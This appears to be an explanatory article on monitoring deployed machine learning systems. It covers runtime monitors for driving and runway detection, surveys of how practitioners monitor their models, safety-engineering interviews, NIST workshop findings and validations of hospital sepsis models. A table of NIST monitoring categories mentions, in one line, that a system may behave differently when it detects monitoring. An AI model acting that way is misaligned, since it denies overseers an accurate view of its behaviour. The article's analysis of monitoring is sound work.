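On single images, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and reduced availability by 0.065. The researchers then evaluated 53 whole drives, 15% of which ended in an accident without the monitor. The monitor prevented half of those accidents, but it reduced availability, measured by how long the car kept moving, by 80%.

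The car stayed stopped after any alarm, so a single false alarm ended the drive. If false alarms occurred independently in 6.5% of images, half the drives would end within about ten images. A real car could start moving again after a false alarm, so the 80% partly reflects the design of the test.

False alarms can also be dangerous. In another experiment in the same paper, a drone has to make an emergency landing, and a monitor rejects landing zones that seem to contain a road or a building. If it rejects every zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when each zone was scored separately, but about a third when the score was based on where the drone would land, because it sometimes rejected a good zone when there was no safe alternative.

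*RESCUE* found that every real monitor it tested usually raised its alarm too late for the robot to recover. Most scoring systems count such an alarm as a correct detection, although it doesn't save the task.

### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested several kinds of monitor on the same task. A model finds the runway in a picture taken from a landing aircraft, so that the system can work out the aircraft's position. The researchers sort monitors into three categories:

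- **Operational design domain monitors** check whether the system is working in the conditions it was designed for. The one in this study compares the aircraft's position and angle with the limits for a normal approach.
- **Out-of-distribution monitors** look for unfamiliar inputs. This one measures each picture's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejects pictures with extreme values.
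- **Out-of-model-scope monitors** look for signs that the model is making an error. This one compares the model's internal values with those from correct detections during training.

The first test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The model made an error on 20.2% of them, under a strict rule about how closely its box had to match the runway. The published results make it possible to calculate how the monitors changed the error rate among accepted pictures:

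| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Availability cost | All pictures rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 23% | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Operational design domain and out-of-model-scope | 37% | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
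| All three | 48% | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected two pictures in five to do so. A monitor that rejected the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The pictures that passed all three checks were only slightly more reliable than the full set.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because their separate gains nearly add up when the monitors are combined. The near-sum is weak evidence for this on this test, since the gains from monitors that rejected pictures at random would nearly add up too. Adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two led to many more rejections without lowering the error rate among accepted pictures.

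A monitor that rejects pictures from outside the operational design domain is useful even when the model's answer happens to be right, because engineers have no evidence that the answer is reliable. They can also write the rules for this kind of monitor in a form that a regulator can check.

The out-of-distribution monitor was much more useful in a second test, in which the researchers degraded the same pictures with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. In heavy fog it caught 96% of the errors but rejected about 95% of all the pictures. Rejecting that many is reasonable for a system designed only for clear weather. The monitor missed most errors under some milder kinds of blur.

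The out-of-model-scope monitor performed poorly on degraded images. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only about 6% of those errors. The monitor relies on the model's internal values, so noise that causes errors in the model can also cause errors in the monitor. It also examines only the boxes the model draws, so it probably has nothing to check when the model finds no runway. Engineers can reduce this problem by running the out-of-distribution monitor before the model, as Dario and colleagues did.

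The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so better monitors may achieve high enough availability. They also treated each picture separately, whereas an aircraft takes many as it descends. A system that could wait for the next picture would lose fewer landings than the availability cost suggests, unless the monitor rejected a long run of similar pictures.

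### What laboratory datasets leave out

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), reports that researchers usually create unusual images by mixing two datasets or adding artificial noise. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they contain only threats that somebody thought of. An overturned lorry, or a pedestrian dressed for winter when all the training pictures date from summer, is harder to imitate. Simulators have the same limitation. Recorded images can also make a system look safer than it is. In one study cited by the survey, simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed.

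Test sets can also contain far more errors than ordinary use, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a higher proportion of real alarms than users would see. The invented monitor catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct predictions. If half of the predictions in a test were wrong, 89% of its alarms would be real, compared with 30% if one in twenty were wrong.

Most studies stop when the monitor raises an alarm, so they don't test the response. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control back to a driver can be hazardous when there is little time to react. The experiments also leave out the people who receive the alarms, though getting staff to pay attention to alarms is a known difficulty in hospitals.

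Much of the evidence on image monitors comes from overlapping groups of researchers in Toulouse, who often reused the same image collections. Their work is more credible because they published unflattering results, but similar tests by manufacturers on their own data would be useful.

An organisation can run a basic version of such a test with fairly little effort by labelling, say, 500 randomly chosen predictions that the monitor accepted, much as the hinge factory's inspector checked unflagged hinges. In the original version of the invented example, about 6 of the 500 would be wrong, compared with about 19 if the monitor shared the model's blind spots.

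## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

An organisation can label 500 of its predictions only if it has kept them and has somebody to label them. Researchers have surveyed people who build and run machine learning systems to find out how many organisations can do this, and two of the surveys seem to conflict. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) found that organisations monitor about 39% of the models they have in production. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of practitioners monitor their systems.

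### Why both figures can be right

The 39% in the first survey is the share of models that are monitored, while the 77% in the second is the share of respondents who said they monitor models. A data scientist who monitors one of her three production models would answer "33%" in the first survey and "yes" in the second. If every respondent were in her position, the results would be 33% and 100%.

Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, give the wording of the first survey's question. It asked people to estimate, from their own experience, the percentage of deployed projects whose models somebody was actually monitoring. The 160 people who answered gave very different estimates:

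| Estimated share of deployed projects with monitoring | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 20% | 33% |
| 20% to 40% | 21% |
| 40% to 60% | 19% |
| 60% to 80% | 8% |
| 80% to 100% | 19% |

About two thirds of these respondents gave an estimate of 20% or more, so they presumably knew of some monitoring. Some people in the lowest group probably did too. If the first survey had simply asked people whether they monitored anything, the share answering yes might have been close to 77%.

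The 39% is an average that gives every respondent's estimate the same weight, so it isn't quite a share of models either. If one person monitored her only project and another monitored one of his 20, the average would be 52.5%, although only 2 of the 21 projects were monitored. The true share could be above or below 39%, depending on whether people with many projects monitor a larger or smaller share of them than people with few.

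The two groups of respondents also differ:

| | 2022 survey (39%) | 2025 survey (77%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 188 from 25 countries | 91 from 11 countries |
| Recruitment | Partner companies and social media | Social media, direct messages and a paid survey site |
| Main countries | Brazil, Turkey, Austria, Germany, Sweden and Italy | Pakistan, Australia and the United States |
| Most common roles | Data scientist, project leader | Machine learning engineer, software developer |
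| Size of organisation or team | 45% work for companies with 2,000 or more employees | 67% work in teams of ten people or fewer |

Neither survey drew a random sample. People who care about monitoring are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, which could have raised the 77%. Naveed and colleagues tried to limit this bias by recruiting people for their experience with machine learning in general. The 2022 survey is probably less affected, because it covered the whole development process and only a few of its questions were about monitoring. But many of its respondents work for companies that cooperate with university researchers, and such companies may be unusual in other ways.

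Monitoring may have become more common between the surveys, but these figures can't show whether it did, because the questions were different. The earlier survey closed in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and most of its respondents worked on models that sort things into categories or predict a number. In the later survey, generative AI was the technique respondents most often said they had used.

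Kalinowski and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 38.50% to 38.83%, which is far too narrow for 160 answers that vary so widely. They drew 1,000 new samples from the answers, and the interval's width matches the uncertainty in the average across those samples. That uncertainty shrinks as more samples are drawn, even if nobody else answers the survey. The real margin for a survey of this size is about 5 percentage points either way, and for the 77% it is about 9. Both margins assume random sampling, so they understate the uncertainty.

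### What counts as monitoring

The 77% breaks down into 47% who use automated monitoring, 19% who check by hand, 9% who rely on feedback from users and 2% who combine these methods. The figure is 68% without those who rely on user feedback, which may arrive only after a failure has caused harm.

Neither survey asked whether the monitor had an alert threshold, whether a particular person received the alarm or whether that person could switch the system off. Respondents could truthfully report monitoring even if their organisation had completed only the first few steps from identifying a hazard to responding to it. Both percentages are therefore best read as upper limits on how often organisations complete all the steps.

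No researcher inspected the systems. Anonymity gave respondents less reason to flatter their employers, but it also prevented Naveed and colleagues from confirming where people worked. They added questions to identify paid respondents who were rushing or had no relevant experience, and excluded two people as a result.

Inspecting deployed models would provide much better evidence. Researchers could pick 50 at random from companies' own lists of models in production and ask to see the last alarm for each and what somebody did about it. This would show the share of models for which an alarm led to action, though only to within about 14 percentage points. The companies that agreed to take part would probably be better than average, so this result would also be an upper limit.

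One result in the 2025 survey suggests that people who don't monitor miss problems. About three quarters of those who monitor said they had run into problems in production, compared with about half of those who don't. But the second group contains only about 20 people, and some teams may have started monitoring because something had gone wrong.

### What people watch

In the 2022 survey, 63% of respondents said that their projects monitored inputs and outputs, 62% said outputs and decisions, and 28% said information about why the model gave its answer. Only 13%, or about 20 people, said that their projects monitored fairness, meaning whether the system works equally well for different groups. Respondents could tick fairness even if only one of their projects monitored it, so the share of models with fairness monitoring is probably lower still.

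Fairness monitoring matters for physical safety as well as discrimination, as SMIRK's results for the construction worker showed, but many organisations lack the data for it. One respondent to the 2025 survey said their team couldn't check fairness across subgroups because it had too little ground truth for some of them. In an interview study of staff at large technology companies, a scientist similarly said that reducing risks to particular social groups requires data on who belongs to them, which is often hard to get.

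Naveed and colleagues sort what their respondents monitor into eight areas:

- the model's performance
- data quality and drift
- response time
- use of computing resources
- reliability of the service
- security and privacy
- fairness
- cost

Respondents didn't list safety when they described their own monitoring, but it came third, behind performance and response time, when the questionnaire offered a set of priorities to choose from. They seem to care about safety when somebody mentions it. Some may regard it as part of performance, but monitoring performance covers safety only if somebody has decided which errors are dangerous.

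Respondents most often named Prometheus and Grafana, tools that record and chart measurements from any kind of software. They can show that a model has become slow or that a server is running out of memory. They can also chart a model's error rate, but an engineer has to supply that number from another source.

### How long problems last

Naveed and colleagues asked how long it takes to identify and fix a problem in production. Of the respondents, 16% said less than a day, 44% said one or two days, and about 40% said three days or more, including 12% who said more than a week.

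If a service makes 100,000 predictions a day and its error rate rises from 2% to 5%, users receive 3,000 extra wrong answers a day. A two-day delay would therefore mean 6,000 extra wrong answers, and a week's delay 21,000. Whether this is serious depends on what the answers are used for and whether anything else catches the errors.

The true delays may be longer, because people can't easily tell when a problem began. If a model has been getting worse for a month, the team may count only from the day somebody noticed. The question also combined the time taken to find a problem with the time taken to fix it. A better monitor would shorten only the first, so it would do little for a team that notices at once and then spends six days retraining the model.

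Many organisations seem likely to be slow to fix a model after a monitoring alarm. In the 2022 survey, 71% of respondents said their organisation did not follow MLOps, a set of practices for automating the release, monitoring and retraining of models. Without this automation, a team has to retrain and release the model by hand after each alarm.

### What people find hard

Respondents to the 2022 survey could name up to three problems at each stage of a project. They gave 249 answers about understanding the problem and its requirements, but only 112 about monitoring. The main monitoring problems they named were having to build their own tools, difficulty choosing metrics and lack of experience.

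Zimelewicz and colleagues report that about three quarters of respondents regarded monitoring as highly relevant. Only about 30% found it difficult, while almost half found deployment difficult. Ready-made platforms may have made monitoring easier, or many respondents may never have tried it. Someone who only tracks response times won't have discovered how hard it is to estimate an error rate without ground truth.

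In the 2025 survey, only about 31 people described their difficulties. Of the problems they raised, 40% concerned the extra work and cost of monitoring, including the time spent on false alarms. Another 31% concerned setting monitors up, such as choosing metrics and alert thresholds, and 21% concerned connecting them to existing systems. Several people who work with generative AI said they check its answers by hand because they can't find suitable tools. One explained that good answers differ so much between fields that a general-purpose monitor isn't feasible.

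Only 8% of the difficulties concerned data, a category that includes missing ground truth, which researchers treat as one of the main obstacles to monitoring. Missing ground truth may matter less to people who mostly monitor response times and inputs, because they can measure these without knowing the right answer. The low share could also be due to chance, since there were so few respondents.

Respondents also chose improvements they would like in monitoring tools. Automatic setup was the most common, with 19% of all choices. Another 12% were for tools that trace connections between business objectives, requirements and metrics. Such a tool could show an engineer which requirement an alarm relates to, provided that the requirement has been written down.

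### Requirements that nobody writes down

In the 2022 survey, 17% of respondents said their projects did not document requirements at all. About 11% said their projects did not consider non-functional requirements, which state how well a system must work, such as how reliably. A team in either position can still monitor its model, but it has no agreed standard to compare the results with.

Teams that do set requirements rarely involve specialists. Project leaders and data scientists each handle requirements in over half of respondents' projects, and requirements engineers in only 11%. Teams most often record requirements in notebooks, which mix notes with program code. This is convenient for data scientists, but an engineer who receives an alarm two years later may not know the notebook exists.

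When asked what makes requirements difficult, 67% of respondents cited managing customers' expectations, 57% cited matching the requirements to the available data, and 34% cited choosing metrics. The last figure doesn't show that most teams choose metrics well, because choosing a metric is easier if nobody asks how it relates to harm.

### Reasons from engineers of safety-critical systems

Naveed and colleagues could not explain why people struggle even with well-studied problems such as data drift, for which many tools exist. Interviews are better for finding reasons because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten people about machine learning in safety-critical systems. Eight worked at five companies, including a car maker, a developer of automated driving and a telecommunications firm, and two were academics with industry experience.

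Five interviewees had trouble defining what to measure and where to set the limits. Many monitors use the model's own confidence score, but a functional safety manager questioned its value by asking "what can actually go wrong here?" Heyn and colleagues recommend finding out how confidence relates to performance before relying on the score. For example, a team could collect 1,000 predictions with scores close to 0.9 and count how many are right. If only 700 are, about three in ten of the predictions a monitor accepts at that score will be wrong.

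Engineers can often describe how a fault in an ordinary component develops into an accident. For example, a worn brake hose leaks, the pressure drops and the car stops too slowly, so a pressure sensor makes a good monitor. But four interviewees said they could see only a machine learning model's inputs and outputs. One of them, a developer and tester of automated driving systems, couldn't tell whether bad behaviour came from misreading the scene, planning the wrong manoeuvre or carrying it out badly. Without knowing how a failure develops, it is hard to decide which early sign to monitor.

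**Suppliers' secrecy.** The same interviewee said one reason for this ignorance is that the company buys its model from a supplier that won't disclose all the details. Full access would let engineers examine the model's internal values, as some of the monitors in the runway experiment do, though engineers often can't explain why a neural network gave a particular answer even then. A buyer could ask for this access before signing the contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

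A car's computer has little capacity to spare, so a monitor has to be small and fast. If a camera takes ten images a second, the system has 100 milliseconds to process each one. A detector that needs 80 milliseconds leaves 20 for the monitor and everything else, and a late warning may be useless. The interviewee suggested the monitor might need its own device, which would add to the price of every car. Most monitors in laboratory experiments don't face this limit.

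Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance on developing machine learning models. The interviews took place before ISO/PAS 8800 was published in 2024, so some of this complaint may be out of date.

The standards fit conventional software better than machine learning, so companies often put the safety requirement on a conventional monitor rather than on the model. A developer of sensor and perception functions objected that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor", and said safety should come from both together.

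A calculation supports this view. Suppose a car may act on at most one dangerous error in 10,000 decisions. If engineers can show that the model makes such an error at most once in 100 decisions, the monitor has to catch 99% of them. Without such evidence, they have to assume that any decision could be wrong, so the monitor has to catch 99.99% of dangerous errors. A monitor that strict would probably also reject many correct decisions. Heyn and colleagues likewise recommend dividing the safety requirement between the model and the monitor, which could make the monitor smaller and faster. The company would then have to specify the training data more carefully to support its claims about the model.

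Engineers who rely on the monitor also have to protect it from faults in the model's software. If both run on the same computer, such a fault could overwrite the monitor's memory or take up all the processing time, and the monitor would fail just when it was needed. The functional safety manager described this as a complication in designs that combine critical and non-critical components.

Ten interviews can show that these problems occur, but not how common they are. The remarks about secrecy and computing power all come from one person. Contacts at the companies suggested whom to interview, and may have favoured people with particular views.

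### Who can act on a warning

Even when engineers solve all these technical problems, nobody may act on their alarms. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies, most of which were large multinationals. The interviewees assess or study social and ethical risks, such as a system treating some groups unfairly. Only two were engineers, so the interviews mainly show how people who review products see the teams that build them.

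The interviewees said that companies reward product teams for launching products. An ethics analyst said that review work earns no revenue and can delay a launch. Participants from four of the companies described formal ethics reviews, but some organisations let teams choose whether to have one. A team with a risky product and a tight deadline has the most to lose from a review, so optional reviews may miss the projects that most need them.

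Responsibility was often unclear. A product manager gave the example of a data set that several teams use to test their products against deliberate attacks. If the data set doesn't represent the products' users, either the researchers who made it or the managers of each product could be at fault, and each may expect the other to check. Another manager described teams that had to decide for themselves what was "fair enough" and worried about liability if they got it wrong. Some reviewers could identify problems but had no power to make anyone fix them.

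Participants also said they had no rigorous way to find these risks after launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. The participants were specialists at some of the best-resourced companies in the industry, so smaller firms were probably no better off in 2022. But this kind of harm is also unusually hard to measure, because a system that slowly changes how people treat each other produces nothing as easy to count as a mechanical failure.

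Rismani and colleagues then asked whether two methods from safety engineering could help. One was STPA, the analysis of controllers, actions and feedback. The other was failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail. The engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

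In the hinge factory, engineers might score a missed crack 9 for severity and 3 for likelihood. Without the load test, they might also score it 9 for difficulty of detection, and the three scores multiply to 243. The load test might lower the detection score to 3 and the result to 81. FMEA therefore gives engineers a reason to think about monitoring while they are still designing the product.

Most participants liked the structure both methods provide, but doubted that they could fill in the details. One researcher said that a future harm might be 10% or 90% likely and nobody could tell which. If the likelihood of the missed crack could range from 2 to 9, its total with the load test would range from 54 to 243, and the ranking would mean little. Participants also asked how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no fixed use.

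These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, after an introduction to each method that lasted about five minutes. They are better evidence about the obstacles to using FMEA and STPA than about whether the methods work. One product manager thought companies would have to hire a new type of person and dramatically change what they reward.

### Six kinds of monitoring

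The most recent evidence comes from NIST, which held three workshops in April and May 2025. They brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues combined notes of what people said with a review of 87 papers, and sorted the results into six categories of monitoring:

| Category | What it checks | An obstacle that participants or researchers reported |
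| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Missing ground truth, and no agreed baseline to compare with |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Different computers keep separate logs |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
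| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and other rules | Rules change, and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's wellbeing | Reports of single incidents miss harm that is spread over thousands of people |

Most of what people described in the two surveys belongs to the first two categories. Workshop participants devoted a larger share of their comments to human factors than the published papers did. Rao and colleagues say this may be a sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

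The hinge factory shows why human factors matter. About 100 of the 120 hinges that the model flags each day are sound, so the inspector may start to look less carefully. If he passes one in ten of the cracked hinges in the bin, about two a day get through, twice as many as the model misses. No test of the model would reveal this, because its detection rate would still be 95%. The factory could measure how many he misses by slipping a few hinges with known cracks into the bin each week.

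Rao and colleagues do not count how many participants shared each problem they record, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring already consider it important. Their report also focuses particularly on generative AI. It is useful for identifying obstacles that the earlier studies missed, especially in logging and incentives.

### Incomplete logs

An engineer investigating a wrong answer needs a record of how the system produced it. Suppose a chatbot answers employees' questions from company documents. A web server receives the question, a search program finds the documents, and a model at another company writes the answer. Each may keep its own log, and if the three logs don't label the question with the same number, the engineer may be unable to tell whether the search program found the wrong document or the model misread the right one.

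Logs can also threaten people's privacy, since they may contain whatever users typed. Workshop participants asked how they could check a system's reliability from its logs without exposing users. Deleting logs after a day protects users but may destroy evidence of a failure before anybody complains. An organisation could keep full records of a small random sample for longer and only totals for the rest, although the sample would probably not include a rare failure. Data protection law and promises to business customers can prevent a company from sharing logs with others who need them.

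Participants pointed out that employees use AI services through personal accounts and on their own devices, even when their employer provides an approved tool. This use leaves no log with the organisation, so the employer may report that it monitors all of its AI systems while unaware of the services its staff prefer.

### Who pays for monitoring

Participants also described weak incentives to monitor. One said that companies need customers to support monitoring, because otherwise customers have no reason to pay for it as an extra feature. Others said that competition pushes companies to release products quickly, even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, and that companies lack reasons to report incidents. A company that reports its failures may appear less safe than a competitor that doesn't check for them.

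Checking answers by hand can take a lot of staff time. If a service gives 100,000 answers a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, checking 1% of them takes about 33 hours of work a day, or four to five full-time employees. Checking 200 answers a day would take less than seven hours. That is enough to notice within a day or two if the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, but not to find a dangerous error that occurs once in 50,000 answers. The company has to decide which kind of error it is looking for before it can tell whether the smaller sample is enough.

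Rao and colleagues heard that money alone isn't enough either. An organisation without enough AI experts may monitor the wrong things and become overconfident. Procedures can also be an obstacle. One participant complained of waiting months for permission to begin even studies exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

Several of these pressures lead organisations to monitor whatever is easiest to measure. Participants called this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Servers record response times automatically, but measuring dangerous errors requires paying for labels. This may also distort what people report in surveys, because a team that doesn't measure fairness is unlikely to notice when it gets worse. Slow responses and overloaded infrastructure made up 39% of the problems that Naveed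 and colleagues recorded, and fairness only 8%.

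## What studies of hospital systems found

Hospitals record what a model predicted and what later happened to the patient, so researchers can test a model in use without relying on its owners' claims. They have repeatedly tested a model that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages a patient's organs. Sepsis is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment can save lives.

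### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes the patient records software in about half of US hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score between 0 and 100, and the hospital picks the score at which staff receive an alert.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. This is how often a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

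*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals were using. The study compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63.

Michigan's staff got an alert when the score reached 6. Of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, the model missed 1,709, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. For every 1,000 stays, this means:

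- 66 involved sepsis.
- The model raised an alert in 181, of which 22 involved sepsis and 159 didn't.
- 44 involved sepsis but had no alert.

About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Doctors had already started treating some of these patients, so they learned nothing new from those alerts. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, or about 5 per 1,000 hospital stays. Staff would have had to investigate about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

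### Why Epic's figures were better

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides disagreed partly over how to identify sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, whereas the Michigan researchers also used clinical signs. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone are an imprecise way to define sepsis.

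The definition of sepsis can make a large difference to a model's measured performance. At another hospital, which identified sepsis cases from diagnosis codes and sent alerts at a score of 5, the same model detected 86% of cases, and about a third of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

Test results also depend on when the scores are recorded. The first model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. If the score rises after the order, a test that includes the later scores credits the model with detecting what the doctor already suspected. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes this problem in an evaluation of 77,000 adults. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's median warning time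 in two county emergency departments was zero minutes.

The meta-analysis combined three studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and calculated an average AUROC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. These differences were not trivial, though studies this large would detect even trivial ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first model with AUROCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

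### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four health systems on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits. For each system, they found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The last two rows of this table follow from their results:

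| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that are real | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per 1,000 visits | About 190 | About 150 | About 80 | About 50 |
| Real alerts per 1,000 visits | 25 | 39 | 21 | 11 |

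The model ranks patients best at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts are correct in Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common. A hospital therefore can't tell from the AUROC alone how many false alarms its nurses will get.

Hospitals can't safely copy each other's thresholds. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of cases. If Emory used Michigan's threshold of 14, its staff would get more alerts than they need to catch 60%.

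The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then from the 60% figure. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

The study also compared two models at each of four sites, which gives some evidence on whether to work on the model or on the system around it. The new model did better than the old one at every site. But the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and at its best site it scored higher than the new model did at Michigan. The site seems to matter about as much as the model. These figures measure how well the models rank patients, and the study wasn't designed to find out whether fewer people died.

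The alerts may also have made the new model look more accurate than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for a patient with failing organs, the model's prediction can count as correct even if the patient has no infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was limited, because sepsis rates stayed the same after the switch and all four sites already used alerts from the old model.

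### Why the same model does better in some hospitals

Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the new model is better at detecting sepsis in patients who arrive with an infection than in those who develop one in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with only 39% at Michigan. If the model caught 70% of the cases that began there and 45% of the rest, it would catch 63% of all cases at Emory and 55% at Michigan, even though its detection rate for each type of patient was the same in both places.

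Length of stay also matters. The median Michigan patient received 93 scores and the median MetroHealth patient 11, so a patient without sepsis had more chances to set off a false alarm at Michigan. Michigan also treats more complicated cases. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

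Hospitals can address some of these differences by taking blood counts sooner, setting their own thresholds or silencing repeat alerts for eight hours. Silencing alerts reduces interruptions, but it doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

### A trial run at Mass General Brigham

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the study, tested the revised model on its own patients before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from March to August 2024. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but clinicians never saw the scores, so the researchers could measure its performance without affecting anyone's treatment.

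Each week, the researchers calculated the AUROC and a measure that reflects how many alerts are real, and they found no decline. They also compared results by sex, race, type of hospital and ward. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

Three options were considered for setting the sepsis alert threshold: catching at least 80% of cases, ensuring that at least 15% of alerts were real, or balancing missed cases against false alarms. The third option gave a threshold of 9, which caught 82% of cases but required staff to assess about nine patients for each one with sepsis.

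Three standard definitions of sepsis gave different results for the same 198,494 visits. The clinical research definition identified 5,832 cases, and the model's AUROC was 0.89. Medicare's quality reporting definition identified 2,366 cases, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the public health surveillance definition identified 3,881, with an AUROC of 0.85. A hospital that changed its definition could therefore see a jump in its monitoring results even if neither the model nor the patients had changed.

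The trial did not cover how to respond to the measurements. Dutta and colleagues did not set how large a weekly decline would require someone to act, and a silent trial didn't need such a threshold. Stanford Health Care has also run models silently. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes Stanford's software for doing this, which tracks performance over time, and reports a test with twelve models.

The four hospital systems in the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues switched the alerts their staff saw from the old model to the new one, and kept the old one running in the background for comparison. They couldn't test both models silently first, because staff depended on the alerts.

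A hospital with live alerts could add the missing steps by having a named doctor investigate any month in which fewer than 11% of alerts were real. At Michigan's rate of about 8,000 visits a month, the 60% threshold would produce roughly 1,550 alerts, about 200 (13%) of them real. If the underlying share stayed at 13%, there would be a false alarm about once in nine years. If it fell to 10%, the hospital would notice in the first month about nine times in ten.

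That check wouldn't reveal whether staff were ignoring the alerts. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, recommend also tracking how often clinicians override alerts, how long they take to act and what happens to the patients. They say most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

### How many hospitals check their models

Since 2023, the American Hospital Association has asked US hospitals about their predictive models, which include sepsis warnings as well as forecasts of missed appointments. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used such models in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Among the users:

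| Evaluation on the hospital's own data | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy of at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias in most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias in at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch, most or all models | Not asked | 58% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch, at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |

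The best-known figures from 2023 are slightly different. Paige Nong and her colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* that 61% of hospitals using predictive models tested their accuracy locally and 44% tested for bias. Healthcare Dive described these as the shares of hospitals that test at all, but judging by the federal figures, they are the shares that test most or all of their models, and many of the other hospitals test a few.

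People have made other errors when repeating the figures. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) applies the 61% and 44% to 2,425 hospitals "using predictive models". That is the number of hospitals that said whether they used models, and only 1,696 of them used them.

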